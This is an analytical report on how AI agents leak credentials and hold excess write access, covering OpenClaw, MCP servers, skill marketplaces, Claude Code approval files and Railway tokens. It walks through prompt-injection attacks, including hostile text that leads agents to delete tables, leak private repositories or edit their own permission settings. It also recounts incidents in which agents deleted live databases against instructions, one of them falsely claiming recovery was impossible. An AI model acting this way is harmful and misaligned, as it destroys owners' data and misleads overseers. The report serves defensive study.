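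Version 2.0 handles new keys more carefully. When an agent needs one, the owner can type it into a masked prompt, and the value never enters the chat or the model's prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the control page and command-line tools will not show a protected value again once the owner has saved it.

An agent that can't ask the secret store for a key may still be able to read it from the store's database file. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the store keeps these values unencrypted in that file. TechSpot reports that the sandbox remains off by default, so the agent's shell commands run directly on the owner's machine. OpenClaw's developers warn more generally that an agent can use file or shell tools to read any plain-text credential within its reach.

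Encrypting the database would help only if the agent could not also access the decryption key. For stronger protection, the documentation recommends an external password vault. OpenClaw also has a proxy that can add keys to approved requests without exposing them to the agent's commands, but the owner has to turn it on.

The release also lets several people work with the same agent. Its developers caution that the sharing controls are not a security boundary. By default, an agent on a shared gateway can read every other agent's transcripts, including those of other users, if it has tools and runs outside the sandbox.

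### What the auditors found

In September OpenClaw published the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme in which, according to OpenAI, security engineers check findings before passing them to a project's maintainers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed flaws: two high-severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw had already fixed everything that needed action, in version 2.0 and a parallel long-term release.

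Several of the flaws came from similar mistakes with permissions:

- Limits did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next. For example, a user with restricted access might ask for a task, and a later step might run without the restriction.
- The program had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name could miss another.
- The gateway sometimes checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
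- Long-running tasks could continue to use access that the owner had since revoked.

These mistakes are harder to avoid in an agent than in a simple website, where a request often finishes within a second. An agent may work for hours, call other agents and return to a file that has since changed, so a permission check at the start is weak evidence that the last step is still allowed.

The audit found no critical flaws, which is a good result for a program with this much access. OpenClaw could still be unsafe to run, because auditors check whether the program follows its rules, and those rules allow an agent to run any shell command without approval.

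### The critics and the maintainers

Critics of OpenClaw tend to object to those rules more than to any one flaw. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher interviewed by Fortune (2026), credited the project with trying to keep users alert but doubted that most of them would fully understand the problems. Patches can't remove the basic tension he described in such systems: the more access an agent has, the more fun and interesting it is, "but also the more dangerous".

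The maintainers largely accept the point. They tell users in the documentation that no setup is perfectly secure and to assume that someone can manipulate the model. In their view, most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". But they reject many vulnerability reports. They built OpenClaw for one owner, or a group who trust each other, so they do not count it as a flaw if members of that group can misuse the agent. They also usually close reports of prompt injection that do not show a way past a login, sandbox or other barrier.

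This is a fair way to sort bug reports, because nobody can patch OpenClaw so that a language model never acts on deceptive text. The default settings also keep out many strangers, since most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent.

The argument is weaker for content that the agent fetches itself. A stranger doesn't need permission to chat with the mail assistant if they can send an email that it will read. The maintainers advise owners to limit the damage a manipulated model can do and to start with "the smallest access that still works". But by default, the agent runs commands with no sandbox and no approval step. The maintainers defend the missing approval step as an intentional choice for the user's convenience.

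For owners who want tighter limits, the documentation provides a configuration that keeps the gateway local and turns off the shell, file and automation tools. With those settings, the mail assistant could no longer search its owner's files for the budget.

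## Where do the keys that agents use leak?

The owner creates an agent's key on a service's website and copies it. The key usually goes into a configuration file next, and then into a running program. From there it can end up in the program's output, a saved command or a public code repository. An API key is a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it. Researchers have found leaked keys at each of these points, but their counts measure different things.

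### Matches, valid keys and misused keys

A pattern search of Moltbook's public posts found 572 strings that looked like API keys. A string can match the format of an OpenAI key, for example, without being a working key.

A key is valid if the service still accepts it. Researchers can often check this with a harmless request, but GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 46% of critical leaked secrets have no automatic check, because they are things like ordinary passwords, private keys and custom tokens. Testing a company's database password means logging in to the database, which the company might reasonably call a break-in.

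Surveys of leaked keys can't show how many were used without their owners' permission, because the evidence is mostly in the services' access logs, which outside researchers rarely see.

Many of the surveys also come from companies with something to sell. GitGuardian sells secret detection, and other security firms have released products alongside their findings. These companies have the tools to search on this scale, but they also benefit when readers assume that text matching the pattern of a key is evidence of a break-in.

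### Configuration files

Suppose the owner of the mail assistant installs an MCP server for a search service so the assistant can search the web. The server needs a key. MCP added OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many of the services behind these servers don't support it, so users have to give the server a long-term key, often through a configuration file.

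Setup guides may make this worse. GitGuardian found that popular MCP guides often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files or commands. An owner who follows such a guide ends up with an unencrypted key in a file, and if they later publish the folder, they publish the key too.

In its report on public GitHub in 2025, GitGuardian counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. Some of the others may work too, since not every type can be checked. Of the valid secrets, 19.2% were Google API keys and 14% were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which typically contain the database's address, username and password, so whoever finds one may need nothing else to get in. Another third were keys for three web search and page-retrieval services, which a thief could mostly use to run up the owner's bill.

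MCP files account for a small share of leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, more than a thousand times the number in MCP files.

The most quoted figures on how MCP servers handle keys, which Ganesan cites, are that 53% rely on static keys and 8.5% use OAuth. They come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published in October 2025 by Astrix, a company that sells protection for the credentials programs use. The research team searched GitHub for MCP servers and downloaded the README file, a project's introductory page, from 5,205 repositories. A language model then classified the credentials each README mentioned. The team did not examine the servers' code.

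About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which reduced the sample to roughly 3,600. The model also failed to identify the type of credential used by 26.4% of the servers. Excluding those, about 86% of the servers that needed a credential used static keys. Skverer warns that the model probably made mistakes even on the simpler question of whether a server needs credentials. Static keys are probably far more common than OAuth, but the percentages are only approximate.

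Among servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables. This keeps a key out of the server's code, but the key is often stored in a configuration file instead.

Keys also turn up in the instruction files that many coding agents load at the start of every session to learn a project's conventions. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in these files. It also repeatedly found troubleshooting notes that attributed an "API key invalid" error to a placeholder, where someone could easily paste the real key as the solution. Any key in an instruction file enters the prompt every session, even if the task has nothing to do with it.

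### A test of 17,022 skills

Skills contain both instructions and code, and either can expose a key. The largest study of this is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, which appeared in April. They tested a sample from SkillsMP, a marketplace for skills, in four stages:

1. **Sampling.** They recorded all 170,226 skills on the marketplace on 12 February 2026, including old ones, and randomly chose 17,022.
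2. **Static search.** They searched the instructions and code for signs of credentials, such as known key formats. They kept a skill if its instructions mentioned a credential near a word such as "send" or "log", or if its code passed one to a function that transmits, prints or saves data. Instructions containing typical prompt injection phrases also qualified. This left 3,156 skills.
3. **Sandbox runs.** They ran each of these skills with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an isolated environment stocked with fake keys. Each fake key had a unique marker, so they could trace it if it escaped. They gave each skill three ordinary runs and three in which outside content, such as a web page, told the agent to reveal the key. A skill stayed in the study if it showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run, and 1,427 did.
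4. **Manual labels.** Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation said it would do. They cleared 907 skills, which had sent credentials only where their stated purpose required it. Of the rest, they labelled 437 vulnerable and 83 malicious.

That makes 520 affected skills, or 3.1% of the sample, with 1,708 separate issues. The malicious skills accounted for 337 of the issues. One of them offered weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker. The other 1,371 issues were mistakes by developers:

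| How the skill exposed a secret | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Printing it in logs, debug output or responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Including it in code, documentation or settings | 249 | 107 |
| Passing it in a command, process parameter or web address | 110 | 77 |
| Leaving it in command history, temporary files or caches | 5 | 5 |

Printed secrets make up 73.5% of the developers' mistakes, or 59% of all issues counting the malicious skills. Chen and colleagues attribute them mainly to debug logging, where a developer has a program print its internal values during testing and forgets to remove the logging code before publishing.

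For 76.3% of the affected skills, a reviewer had to read the instructions and the code together to see the leak. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's password to a function that forwards it to an address not listed in the documentation. An ordinary code scanner would find only a function that sends whatever it receives, and a person reading only the instructions would see a normal login step.

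Because the sample was random, it suggests that about 5,200 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP probably had such problems in February, give or take about 400 from sampling error. Other marketplaces may have very different rates.

The tests could have missed some leaks. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and did not follow keys copied from one variable to another. Each sandbox run had a two-minute limit, so a skill that leaked later would have passed.

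Chen and colleagues also write that 89.6% of the affected skills leak credentials "during normal execution". That is hard to reconcile with their own labels, which show that 237 of the 520 leaked only when the hostile text was present. The other 283, or 54%, leaked consistently without an attack. A newer model that better resists prompt injection might reduce the 237, but it wouldn't help with a skill that prints the key every time.

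### How a printed key reaches the model

When an agent runs a script, anything the script prints goes into the model's prompt, like any other tool result. If a developer ran the script by hand, the same text would appear on their own screen and scroll away. The platform can't distinguish results from leftover debugging output, so if the mail assistant runs a script that prints an access token followed by the budget total, the model receives both.

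If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives any token in the prompt. The platform may also save the token in a transcript. The token stays in the prompt for later steps, where the model can repeat it in an answer or include it in a tool call, and anyone who can message the agent can ask for it.

One skill in the study connected agents to Google Workspace and printed both the access token and the refresh token that renews it. Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that planted text could get the agent to reveal both tokens.

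MCP servers have the same weakness. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a secret can reach the model without any line of code that sends it anywhere, so a developer looking for code that sends data out of the machine would find nothing suspicious. A tool may put a secret in the prompt by returning more data than the task needs, or by failing with an error message that contains the password it tried to use. Secrets can also remain in logs in plain text long after the task ends.

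Yan and colleagues analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found possible leaks in 1,317 of them, or 12.4%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 3.1% that Chen and colleagues found for skills, because it includes leaks of personal information such as email addresses and comes from tracing paths through the code without running it. Chen and colleagues' static search flagged 18.5% of the skills in their sample, but they confirmed only 3.1% after sandbox runs and manual review. Many of the 1,317 servers might likewise turn out to be harmless.

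An agent can also print secrets even when no skill or server has a flaw. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. A human programmer might also list the environment variables to find a missing setting, but wouldn't normally send the whole list to another company.

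Sometimes the key's owner gives it to the agent. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* gives the example of a developer who pastes a failing request, including its key, into the chat to ask why it doesn't work. It also describes a researcher's test of Grok Build, an xAI coding agent that was uploading developers' entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a test key and a database password in a settings file, and both appeared unaltered in the uploaded data.

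### Do coding assistants leak more keys?

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance, such as a mention of Claude or Copilot in the commit messages, in 72% of the cases where a developer had written a secret into a skill. They suggest that coding assistants may be spreading insecure habits. But they don't report how often these signs appear in skills without leaked secrets. People who write skills for AI agents probably use AI a lot, so the rate there could also be about 72%.

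GitGuardian found that commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes this as coding tools doubling the leak rate "compared to human developers". That overstates the finding, because the 1.5% figure includes commits made with AI.

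The comparison also doesn't show that Claude Code caused the difference. People may use it more for new projects that connect to many outside services, and a commit with more code has more places where a key could appear. GitGuardian cautions against blaming the tool alone, since a person still decides what to accept and publish.

Public commits rose by 43% in 2025, while new secrets rose by 34%. Secrets per commit therefore fell by about 6%, even as coding assistants spread. The total number of new secrets still reached a record because people published much more code.

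### Passwords in saved approvals

By default, Claude Code asks the user before running most shell commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that allows the command in future sessions. The rule is sometimes a general pattern, such as any command that runs the project's tests, and sometimes the exact command. If the exact command contains a database password, the rule stores that password in plain text.

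Claude Code keeps these rules in a file called `settings.local.json` inside the project folder. The file is supposed to stay on the user's computer, so Claude Code adds it to a list of files that Git, the version-control program, should ignore. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, this protection fails in several ordinary situations:

- The list applies only to that computer, so it does nothing for someone who copies the project to another one.
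- If the folder becomes a Git repository only later, the file may never have been added to the list.
- Git keeps tracking a file that is already in the repository, whatever the list says, so each new approval can go into the next commit.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for the file in November 2026 and found 104,185 copies, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one secret. Together they held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. In half of the affected repositories, the file had been public for at least 217 days.

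Apiiro did not test whether any of the secrets worked. It counted a string if it matched a known key format, or if it was a password or token next to the address of a public server. An AI reviewer also had to agree. That is stronger evidence than a format match alone, but weaker than a successful login. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro doesn't say whether anyone misused the secrets.

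A wider search that included older versions of the file, shared team settings and agents' transcripts brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. Cornelißen calls these secrets "echte" (real), but Apiiro's checks could not establish that.

Long files were much more likely to contain a secret. One in ten files over 8 kilobytes did, compared with fewer than one in 500 files under 500 bytes. A file is usually long because someone has approved many commands, so the people who use the agent most may be the most exposed. Even a security practitioner at ironPeak described approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, and later finding database passwords and API keys in the repository's history.

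The ordinary program around the model saves the rule, so a better model wouldn't fix this. Apiiro reproduced the problem with recent Claude models. It also compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved full commands in a project file by default.

Two widely used secret scanners, gitleaks and TruffleHog, both failed to flag leaks in 215 of the 1,122 files. Scanners look mainly for recognizable key formats, so they can miss a password in the middle of a command, which can look like any other word.

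Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, responded that the tool had not been filtering secrets out of saved commands. He said his team was considering a simple scan but gave no date.

The same file can also leak through published software packages. When a developer publishes to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the tool includes Claude Code's settings from the project folder by default. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* reports that the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428 of them. Of those files, 33 contained live credentials.

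That is 7.7% of the files, about seven times Apiiro's rate on GitHub. Package authors may run more commands that need a login, such as the publishing command, but the two companies may also have counted secrets differently. TechTalks doesn't explain how Lakera determined that the credentials were live.

### Secrets that survive deletion

Deleting a key from a public repository removes it only from the current version. Git keeps the earlier versions, which anyone can read. Apiiro found 734 secrets, in 509 repositories, that were no longer in any current copy of the approvals file but were still in its history.

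Secrets are harder to remove from forks, which are copies of a repository under other people's accounts. Deleting a file from the original doesn't automatically delete it from its forks. Apiiro found 211 forks that contained the same secrets as the 74 repositories they came from.

Chen and colleagues saw this happen after they reported all 520 affected skills to SkillsMP. The marketplace began work within 48 hours and eventually removed all 83 malicious skills. Developers fixed 91.6% of the skills that had secrets written into them, which would be 98 of 107, although the paper also states in one place that all 107 repositories had removed their secrets. More than 50 forks still contained secrets that the original developers had removed. Chen and colleagues call those credentials "active" but don't describe testing whether they still worked. They also give no repair rate for the much larger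 group of 352 skills that printed secrets.

Secrets can also leak through images. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes coding agents that attached screenshots to their work so that colleagues could review it, and published those screenshots where anyone could see them. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on GitHub. Some of them exposed secrets that a text-only scanner would miss.

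Once a key has been public, the reliable fix is to cancel it and issue a new one, which makes every old copy useless, but many owners don't do this. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% in January 2026.

Most of those keys predate today's agents, so AI can't be the main reason they are still valid. GitGuardian's explanation is that cancelling them could break something. If several programs use the same key, the owner has to find and update all of them before cancelling it, or the ones they miss will stop working that day. Leaving a leaked key valid may cause no visible trouble for years. At the latest rate of decline, about half of the keys from 2022 would still work in 2029.

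## How far does agents' write access exceed what their tasks need?

An agent that makes a mistake, or a thief who copies its key, can do only what the key permits. Excess authority is whatever a credential permits beyond what the task uses. If a mail assistant's key gives full control of mail and files, the excess includes the ability to permanently delete mail. A key can also give access to more data than the task needs. An assistant that answers questions about the budget may need only one folder but have a key to all of them.

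Excess write access is hard to measure because someone must first establish what the task needs, and an owner may ask the same agent for a summary one day and a clean-up the next. Researchers have had more success measuring it in the programs that connect agents to services, because the code shows what those programs do.

### Database servers with administrator accounts

The most direct measurement comes from Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, a study of MCP servers that connect agents to databases. They started with 10,862 servers in two public collections and found 272 that work with SQL, the standard language for database commands. They could obtain the code of 254. For each server, they compared two things:

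- **The access its setup material asks for.** This includes the installation instructions, the permission statements and the connection settings.
- **The operations in its code.** These include complete database commands, code that assembles commands, and calls to database libraries.

The researchers sorted the database access that each server's setup material called for, and the access its code used, into three levels: reading data, changing data, and administering the database, which includes creating and deleting tables. A server had excess authority if its setup material called for a higher level than its code used.

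That was true of 207 servers, or 81.5%. The setup material for 47 servers explicitly called for a root account, a superuser account or "all privileges", each of which gives nearly complete control. Yet 31 of those 47 servers contained only commands that read rows or add new ones. An account with only those two rights could not change or delete existing records. The recommended account for one server was a superuser account, even though the server's code only read three tables of metadata.

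Ma and colleagues also found database credentials written directly into 46 of the repositories, including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. They excluded placeholders but don't report trying the credentials on the original databases.

The study measured documentation and code, not live deployments. An owner might create a read-only account despite the instructions, or reuse an administrator account when the instructions don't call for one. Some of these servers may have no users. Ma and colleagues could get only 123 of the 254 running, because the others had incomplete code, missing components or special requirements. But the pattern also appears among the servers that ran. Of the 47 servers with instructions to grant complete control, 33 ran, and 22 of those only read and added rows, the same two-thirds share as in the full group.

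The 81.5% could be too high or too low. Some database servers offer a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Such a server may have few commands in its own code, so the comparison could understate the access it needs. On the other hand, the three levels don't reflect which data a server can reach, so a server that needs one table but can read the whole payroll would count as having no excess.

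### A deletion that passes every check

Ma and colleagues then used an analytics server on a test system to show what excess access allows. The server was meant to read data for reports, but its database account had administrator rights. An ordinary reporting query worked as expected, but when the researchers added hostile text to the material the agent was working from, the agent used the server to delete a table of user IDs, names and email addresses.

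| Step | Check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text enters the model's prompt | None | The prompt accepts any text |
| The model requests a call to the server's query tool | Does the request fit the tool's format? | The tool takes a database command, and this is one |
| The server sends the command to the database | Does the connection belong to a valid account? | The server logged in with the correct password |
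| The database receives the command | May this account delete tables? | The account has administrator rights |

The database then deleted the table and recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account, which was accurate.

The database checks only the account. It has no information about which program is using that account, what the owner installed the program to do, or what text the model has just read. If a reporting server and a maintenance server share an account, the database can't distinguish their commands. The log also names only the account, so someone reading it later couldn't tell from it that a reporting tool had deleted a table.

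With a read-only account, the last check would have blocked the deletion, however persuasive the text was. Ma and colleagues don't report how often the hostile text worked, so the demonstration shows that the deletion is possible but not how likely a given model is to carry it out. They also propose a separate check for servers that share an account.

### What MCP applications can do to a computer

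Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where excess access can extend well beyond a database. In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the code of 2,562 MCP applications for functions that use sensitive resources. They found network functions in 1,438 applications (56%) and system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%). They also found file functions in 613 (24%) and functions that work directly with memory in 25.

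These figures show what the code can do, which may be no more than its task requires. A web search server, for example, has to use the network. Excess authority comes from how the applications run. A phone app needs the user's permission to open the contacts or the camera, but an MCP server on a laptop can typically do anything its user can. The web search server therefore also has access to the user's private files, and an update or a flaw in its code could cause it to read them even if the current code never does.

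Li and colleagues conclude that less popular applications tend to use dangerous functions more aggressively, because those with 0 to 10 stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. Their own table suggests otherwise. The totals for all the popularity groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications in the study, so they appear to have counted applications and labelled them as calls. Dividing by the size of each group gives nearly the opposite result:

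| GitHub stars | Applications | Network functions | System functions | File functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

Popular applications probably do more and have more code, so a search is more likely to find such functions in them. The table doesn't show that they are less safe, but a high star count is no evidence that an application has limited powers.

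A code search can also miss what a program does. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested their own scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. Its code analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it could not yet analyse JavaScript. Running the servers in a sandbox flagged all nine. But five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score despite having different flaws, so the sandbox test may have detected something they all do rather than the flaws themselves. The test set included no harmless servers, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

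### More tools than the user needs

A single server may also offer far more tools than its user intends to use. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server had more than 90. A developer who installed it to read pull requests (proposed changes to a project) also gave the agent tools for deleting files and the logs of automated jobs. Most agent applications had no easy way to turn off unwanted tools.

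A server can add tools after the user has approved it, and Errico and colleagues report that almost all agent applications accept new tools automatically. If the operator of a remote server added a tool for deleting whole repositories, agents already connected to the server could use the tool without anyone approving it.

A single tool can be too broad. Errico and colleagues give the example of the data company Snowflake, whose official server had a tool that accepted any SQL command. A safer tool would return the revenue for a given month, using a query that a person had already reviewed. The model would choose only the month and year, so hostile text could at worst get it to choose the wrong ones. But somebody has to write a separate tool for each kind of question, and the agent can't answer a question nobody anticipated.

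The coding agent Devin had a similar problem with a tool for putting a program online during testing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a study of eleven attacks on agents, explains that the tool could open any of the machine's network ports to the public. A malicious web page could get Devin to start a file server and use the tool to put the machine's entire file system online.

Removing a tool doesn't reduce what the credential behind it permits. If the agent also has a shell and can find the credential, it can contact the service directly without using the server's tools.

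### One token for public and private code

The GitHub case that Ganesan describes shows how excess access to data can combine with the ability to write. It was a demonstration on a test account, not an attack on a real user. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two of the security company's researchers set it up, with a public repository containing a Pac-Man game and several private ones containing personal information:

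1. The researchers posted an issue on the public repository, as anyone on GitHub could. It complained that the game's author deserved more recognition.
2. Playing the part of the owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent read the issue, which told it to look through the author's other repositories and add what it learned to the game's documentation.
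4. The agent read the private repositories, which its access to the account allowed.
5. It put the information in a pull request on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent needed only read access to one public repository to look at the open issues. It also had read access to the private repositories and write access to the public one, and the leak depended on both. With a token limited to the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to publish. Without write access, it could not have opened the pull request, although it might still have leaked the information through another tool. In a blog post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison (2025) points out that the server alone supplied every part of his "lethal trifecta".

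Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who read every request would have to recognize a read of a second repository as suspicious, and such reads are often legitimate.

Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the researchers did not exploit a bug in the server. The server worked as designed, with the user's own account, so GitHub could not fix the problem just by patching it. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own product can enforce. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another. Claude 4 Opus is now an old model, and newer ones may well recognize such a crude request, but the token would still give them the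 same access if they didn't.

### Agents that can edit their own limits

A coding agent needs to edit files, but sometimes the files it can edit include the settings that limit it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes this flaw in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could edit its own settings file, which listed the commands it could run without asking the user and the MCP servers it could connect to.

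An attacker could therefore plant text in something Amp was likely to read, telling it to change the settings. One version of the attack added commands to the approved list, and another connected Amp to a server the attacker controlled. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine.

A review of permissions can easily miss this kind of excess. Amp's rules required approval before it ran an unfamiliar command, but its actual access included anything it could give itself permission to do. A change to its permissions would also remain after the malicious text was gone, as with OpenClaw's outdated list of protected settings.

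A system's "trusted computing base" is the set of parts its security depends on. An agent's approval settings are part of it, so the agent should not be able to change them. The recommended fix is to block the agent from writing to the settings file and require a person to approve any change. Amp's task was to edit the developer's code, so this restriction would have barely affected its work.

### Replit deletes a live database

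Excess write access can cause harm even without an attack. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in business software, was building an app on Replit, a service where an AI agent writes and runs the code. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database after nine days of work. The database held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. SaaStr says the agent's database queries returned empty results, and it responded by running destructive commands. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the platform did not enforce it.

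The agent could do this because Replit used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr says its team had never considered that the two could be the same. An agent building an app has good reason to delete and recreate test tables, but on Replit the permission to do so also covered live data.

The agent then told Lemkin that it could not restore the database, which was false. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr calls the statement a lie but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so a wrong guess would explain it just as well.

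Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Replit had backups and could restore the whole project with one click, he said, according to The Stack. He announced separate databases for development and production, better recovery features and a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the database separation was initially in beta.

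According to Replit's *Production databases*, the agent can change the development database but not the production one, though it can usually view production data through a read-only copy. If the agent deletes a column during development, the production database changes only when the user publishes the app. Replit first warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval.

This would have prevented the deletion that Lemkin described. But the published app needs to write to the production database, and the agent writes the app's code, so a bug in that code could still damage real records. An app can also use another company's database, with the password stored among the project's secrets, and Replit's separation may not cover that database.

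### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Nine months later, a different agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

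The agent had no credential for that, so it searched for one and found a Railway token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's API deleted the volume containing the production database without requiring confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, and the backups were lost too.

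PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of any transcript. The explanation does fit the sequence of events, and it confirms that the prompt included a rule against destructive actions, which, like the code freeze at Replit, was only a written instruction.

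Mahmoud Abdelwahab, Railway's head of solutions, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company has since recovered all the data. The ordinary backups had only appeared to be gone, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He acknowledges that the token had the widest access possible and that Railway's token page had not made the choice of access clear. Before the incident, a volume deleted through the website could be restored for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Railway has now added the 48-hour delay to the API.

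Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", while Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and says a project token can be limited to one environment. A developer at The Daily WTF tried creating a project token and found no way to limit what it could do.

These accounts are easier to reconcile if the tokens restrict where someone can act but not what they can do there. A staging token would have kept the agent away from the live database, but Crane wanted to manage domains, presumably including those of the live service. A production token might still have let the agent delete the live database. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect through OAuth.

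### The mistake and the permission

Both models made a serious mistake. One ran destructive commands during a freeze, and the other deleted a volume without checking what was on it. Better models should make such mistakes less often, and Crane fairly complained that he was already paying for a leading model. But the size of the loss depended on permissions people had set up beforehand. If Replit's agent had made the same mistake with a separate development database, Lemkin would have lost some test records. If Cursor had found no token, it would have had to stop or ask for one.

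The PocketOS token is a clear case of ambient authority, since it happened to be in a file the agent could read. Crane says he would never have stored it there if he had known what it could do. Storing it elsewhere would have reduced the risk, but the company had to keep it somewhere, so a token that could change only domains would have been safer still.

Replit responded by removing the agent's permission to change live data, while Railway still lets the API delete data and made deletions reversible. Railway's approach is less disruptive for customers whose own programs rely on the API, and it also helps when a person deletes data by mistake. But it doesn't stop an agent from copying or publishing data, and someone has to notice the deletion within 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. A company that lost its database on a Friday afternoon and discovered it on Monday morning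 would have been too late.

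## How have attackers used leaked keys and writable content?

The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed data by mistake, but attackers also look for agents' keys, often to run language models at someone else's expense.

The evidence for these attacks varies in strength. In a confirmed case, an attacker took something from a real victim. Decoys are fake servers or keys that researchers leave for attackers to find, so they record real attackers but no real losses. In a demonstration, researchers carry out the whole attack themselves, which shows it can work but not that anyone else has done it.

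### Three weeks on METR's key

In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR (2026) has published its own account of this confirmed theft. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server, with a web app to manage them. The researcher had put the app behind a Google login, but its AI-written code contained a flaw that silently turned the login off. What followed required little skill:

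1. The attacker found the app. METR suspects that they searched lists of new websites for names that suggested language models or agents.
2. They asked an agent on the server for its model provider's API key, and the agent revealed it.
3. They added a login key of their own to the server so that they could come back.
4. Over three weeks, they used the API key to run public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

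The server was open to the internet for only several days, but the thief could use the stolen API key without access to the server because the key was a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has it.

METR was slow to notice because it often runs very large tests and was used to strange error messages from model providers. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and it now reviews any app its researchers want to put online.

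METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards. The researcher had no access to those keys, so the thief didn't get them either. Least privilege worked as intended here, but it didn't limit the bill.

In May, attackers tried again, apparently for money and possibly to get access to the most advanced models. They used agents to look for flaws in METR's public services and tried to trick staff into giving up their logins, but are not known to have stolen anything. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database tool with a bug that could reveal unpublished test data. The attackers probed the tool, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug, which an independent researcher reported.

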